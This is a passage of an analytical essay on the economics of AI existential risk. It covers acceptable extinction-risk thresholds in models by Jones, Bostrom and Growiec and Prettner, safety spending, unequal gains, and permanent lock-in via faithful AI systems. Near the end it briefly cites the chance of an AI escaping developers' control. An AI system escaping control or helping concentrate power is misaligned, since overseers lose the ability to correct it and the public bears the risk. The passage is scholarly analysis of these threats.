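The choice between the measures is less arbitrary, because most estimates of how people treat risk favour something like the second, where utility has a ceiling. Without a ceiling, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing. But the estimates come from choices about ordinary sums of money, and nobody has observed people choosing whether to become fifty times richer.

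### Longer lives

In Jones's second model, people take a single risk when they adopt the AI, and the economy would grow by 2% a year without it. The table gives the highest acceptable risk.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | Growth of 10% | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (close to 6 + ln c) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
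| Faster (7 − 1/c) | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For infinite consumption, the limit in the middle row is half the 14% from the simple calculation, because ordinary growth would eventually make people rich anyway. Halving the death rate, which in this model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, matters far more because a second century of life does not lose value in the way a second car does.

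Jones points out a weakness in the model, which treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's risk is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is much worse, and they should want lower risk limits than the model's.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the argument from longer lives furthest. He considers only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it would lengthen the average life as long as the risk of killing everyone was below

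1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk. When he allows for discounting and for safety research that reduces the risk over time, he finds that the best plan is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it.

A commenter on the forum version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. People also care what happens to their children and to the world after they die, so even a strictly selfish count of years leaves out much of what they want. Bostrom defends the calculation as an examination of one part of a wider moral view. That is fair, but it means the 97% figure should not be used as a policy.

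### What a careful planner would pay

Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk from transformative AI (TAI) a benevolent planner, acting for everyone, would accept. In their preferred case, utility has a ceiling and successful TAI raises annual growth from 1.75% to 30%. The planner would then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If TAI were certain to end humanity eventually, the planner would build it only if extinction was at least 196 years away.

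These limits are so strict largely because Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. A year of life is then worth roughly 430 times a year's consumption, so extra consumption is worth little compared with staying alive. Jones's figure is six times a year's consumption, and with it the same calculation gives a limit of about 16%. The planner would still refuse TAI if the risk were near Geoffrey Hinton's 50%, but might well accept a risk of 5%.

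Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up for safety if nobody could halt development. Even with no ceiling on utility, the planner would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, because an economy growing by 30% a year becomes eight times larger in seven or eight years. The first few years would be miserable, but people would reach every later level of wealth only seven or eight years later than they otherwise would.

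The 87.5% is what safety would be worth, whether or not money can buy it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) also accounts for how much risk spending can remove. In its main example, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

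That figure gives no weight to future generations. It is high because American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said the right amount was at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Even if spending had grown a hundredfold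 since then, it would be less than 2% of Jones's minimum.

There is a strong case for spending much more on AI safety, but only a weak one for any particular sum. Nobody has tried to spend $310 billion on it, so we can only guess how effective the money would be. About 400 people worked on alignment in 2022, and a field that small could not have used such a sum well at short notice.

### Whose risk, and whose gain

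Jones's main calculations give everyone the same consumption, and Growiec and Prettner set inequality aside. Jones does note that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people because extra income would improve their lives more, but this gives poor people a reason to gamble only if the income reaches them.

The earlier example of an economy with ten households, one of which owns all the capital, shows how much this matters. Every household starts with a utility of 6, and c is its income as a multiple of its starting income.

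| Household | Income before and after | Highest acceptable risk if utility is 6 + ln c | Highest acceptable risk if utility is 7 − 1/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage earner who gains nothing | 6 → 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Wage earner, no redistribution | 6 → 10 | 8% | 6% |
| Owner, no redistribution | 46 → 910 | 33% | 14% |
| Wage earner, half of capital income shared equally | 6 → 55 | 27% | 13% |
| Owner, half of capital income shared equally | 46 → 505 | 29% | 13% |

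A 10% risk of extinction is worth taking for all ten households if there is redistribution, but only for the owner if there is not. A household whose wages fell should oppose transformative AI even if it were perfectly safe.

So whether a given risk is acceptable depends on how people will share the gains. Growiec and Prettner worry that a few political leaders and company heads will decide for everyone, and that these people are unusually willing to take risks. They may also have the most to gain. An owner in the table could be as cautious as anyone else and still choose a risk that was bad for the neighbours.

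Gains in lifespan might reach more people than gains in income, because many medicines are cheap to make once discovered. But the acceptable risk still depends on access. If a person had only a one-in-twenty chance of getting Bostrom's 1,400 years, and would otherwise live the usual 40, the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 63%, and for someone certain to go without, it would be zero.

### When poverty and powerlessness count as a catastrophe

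Extinction is the only disaster discussed so far, but an existential catastrophe can also be a loss that people survive, if it is drastic and permanent. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, and the philosopher Toby Ord both define this loss as the loss of humanity's potential.

Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of existential catastrophe. People may die out, survive without ever developing technology to its full extent, or develop it and then ruin their prospects. They may also develop it in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", which he calls flawed realisation. A bad economic settlement could only be a catastrophe of this last kind, and only if it were both dismal and irremediable.

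It could be one without the other. In his earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, Bostrom calls a harm endurable if people can recover from it or cope with it. A family that cannot afford food because machines have outbid it for land is not coping. It is harder to classify a family that lives well on payments from the owners but has no vote and no prospect of one. That family has lost something important, but many people in history have had less money and less freedom and still thought their lives worth living.

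The definitions also leave open whose potential matters, which economics cannot settle. If ten thousand owners and their descendants filled the galaxy with happy people while everyone else died poor, someone who adds up welfare across all of history could conclude that humanity had largely fulfilled its potential. But the same history would be a catastrophe to someone who thinks a civilisation has failed if it abandons nearly all its members.

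It is also unclear what counts as losing potential. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) discusses whether to define the loss in terms of potential or expected value. If a bad settlement has a 1% chance of ever ending, a much better future is still possible, so in one sense the potential survives. But the expected value of the future has fallen nearly as far as if the chance were zero. Expected value seems the better guide here, because so small a chance would be little comfort to people waiting for the settlement to end.

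### Settlements that end and settlements that do not

Many bad settlements in the past ended because the people who enforced them died, quarrelled or changed sides. A settlement with a 2% chance of collapsing each year lasts 50 years on average, which could ruin the lives of two generations but would not be an existential catastrophe. If the yearly chance is one in a million, it lasts a million years on average.

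Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman have examined whether AGI could bring about the second kind, which they call lock-in. A ruler's wishes now pass through successors and officials who reinterpret them. Digital systems could store detailed goals without error and make exact copies of the AIs that pursued them, so both would survive the death of a ruler or the loss of a building. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution built on such systems could last for millions of years or longer if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

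This argument is about what is possible, and its conditions are demanding. The AIs would have to remain faithful through every upgrade, and no rival could be strong enough to overthrow them. The founders would also have to want permanence, though they might prefer to be able to change their minds. Still, AI that reliably does what its operators want would meet the first condition, so making AI safe to use also makes lock-in easier.

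Concentrated ownership alone does not meet these conditions. A country where one family owns every machine can still tax that family next year, provided elections work and the army obeys the result. A settlement that gives everybody a generous income could still be permanent if nobody outside the ruling group could alter it. Whether people can still change the rules is therefore a better test of lock-in than how much they receive. For the same reason, the ways obedient AI could be used to concentrate power are more worrying than a fall in labour's share of income.

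### Extinction, the quality of survival, and fair shares

If a bad settlement can be permanent, people who want to protect the future have to decide how to divide their effort between preventing it and preventing extinction. Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys all the generations to come. Extinction is also worse because survivors can repair a bad society.

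Maxipok is flawed because it treats every OK outcome alike. Suppose one policy gives a 90% chance of an OK outcome worth 20 out of 100, and another gives an 88% chance of one worth 60. Under maxipok, the first is better, although the second has almost three times the expected value (52.8 against 18). Bostrom could reply that a future worth only 20 may count as a flawed realisation, but then which policy is better under maxipok depends on exactly where he draws the line between flawed and OK outcomes. He does say that maxipok is only a guide to priorities and has no absolute validity.

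The philosopher William MacAskill argued in 2025 that improving the futures in which people survive deserves much more attention, largely because there is more room for improvement there than in reducing extinction risk. If people have an 80% chance of surviving, and survival brings on average a tenth of the value of the best future, the expected value is 8% of the maximum. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise it to 10%, while doubling the value of survival instead would raise it to 16%.

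The best objection is that nobody knows how to double the value of survival. Almost everybody agrees that extinction would be bad, but people disagree about what an excellent society would look like, and later generations may undo whatever this one arranges. MacAskill's case is therefore much stronger if lock-in is near, because choices made soon would last. If lock-in is impossible or centuries away, it looks wiser to prevent extinction and leave the rest to later generations.

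Others would start with people now alive and with fair shares. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that total output, utility and survival leave out much of what makes a life good, including health, relationships and control over one's own affairs. Ruan adds that beyond critical thresholds, gains in one respect cannot compensate for losses in another. On that view, the great wealth of ten thousand owners could not make up for billions of people lacking food or a say in decisions.

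This captures what is wrong with the table's third row better than any sum of utilities does. But Ruan deliberately offers no formula, so we can't use the theory to work out how much extra risk of extinction would be worth accepting for a fairer settlement. This gap is serious because a policy that made shares fairer and extinction likelier might be worse for the poor themselves. Concern for people now alive doesn't settle when to build superintelligence either. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should want it sooner than the comfortable do, though this again assumes that they would get its benefits.

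All three positions support spending far more on safety than the world does now, since Jones's figures count only people who are already alive. They disagree when a safety measure also concentrates power. In the earlier example, licensing three developers instead of twenty cut the chance of an AI escaping within ten years from 87% to 26%. If one escape in ten led to extinction, licensing would raise the chance of survival from about 91% to 97%. Someone who followed maxipok would favour the licences unless they made a permanent bad settlement more likely. Someone who followed MacAskill would favour them only if the concentration of power reduced the value of surviving by less than about 6%. Someone who put fair shares first would want to know what the three companies owed everyone else, and who could enforce it, before accepting either argument.
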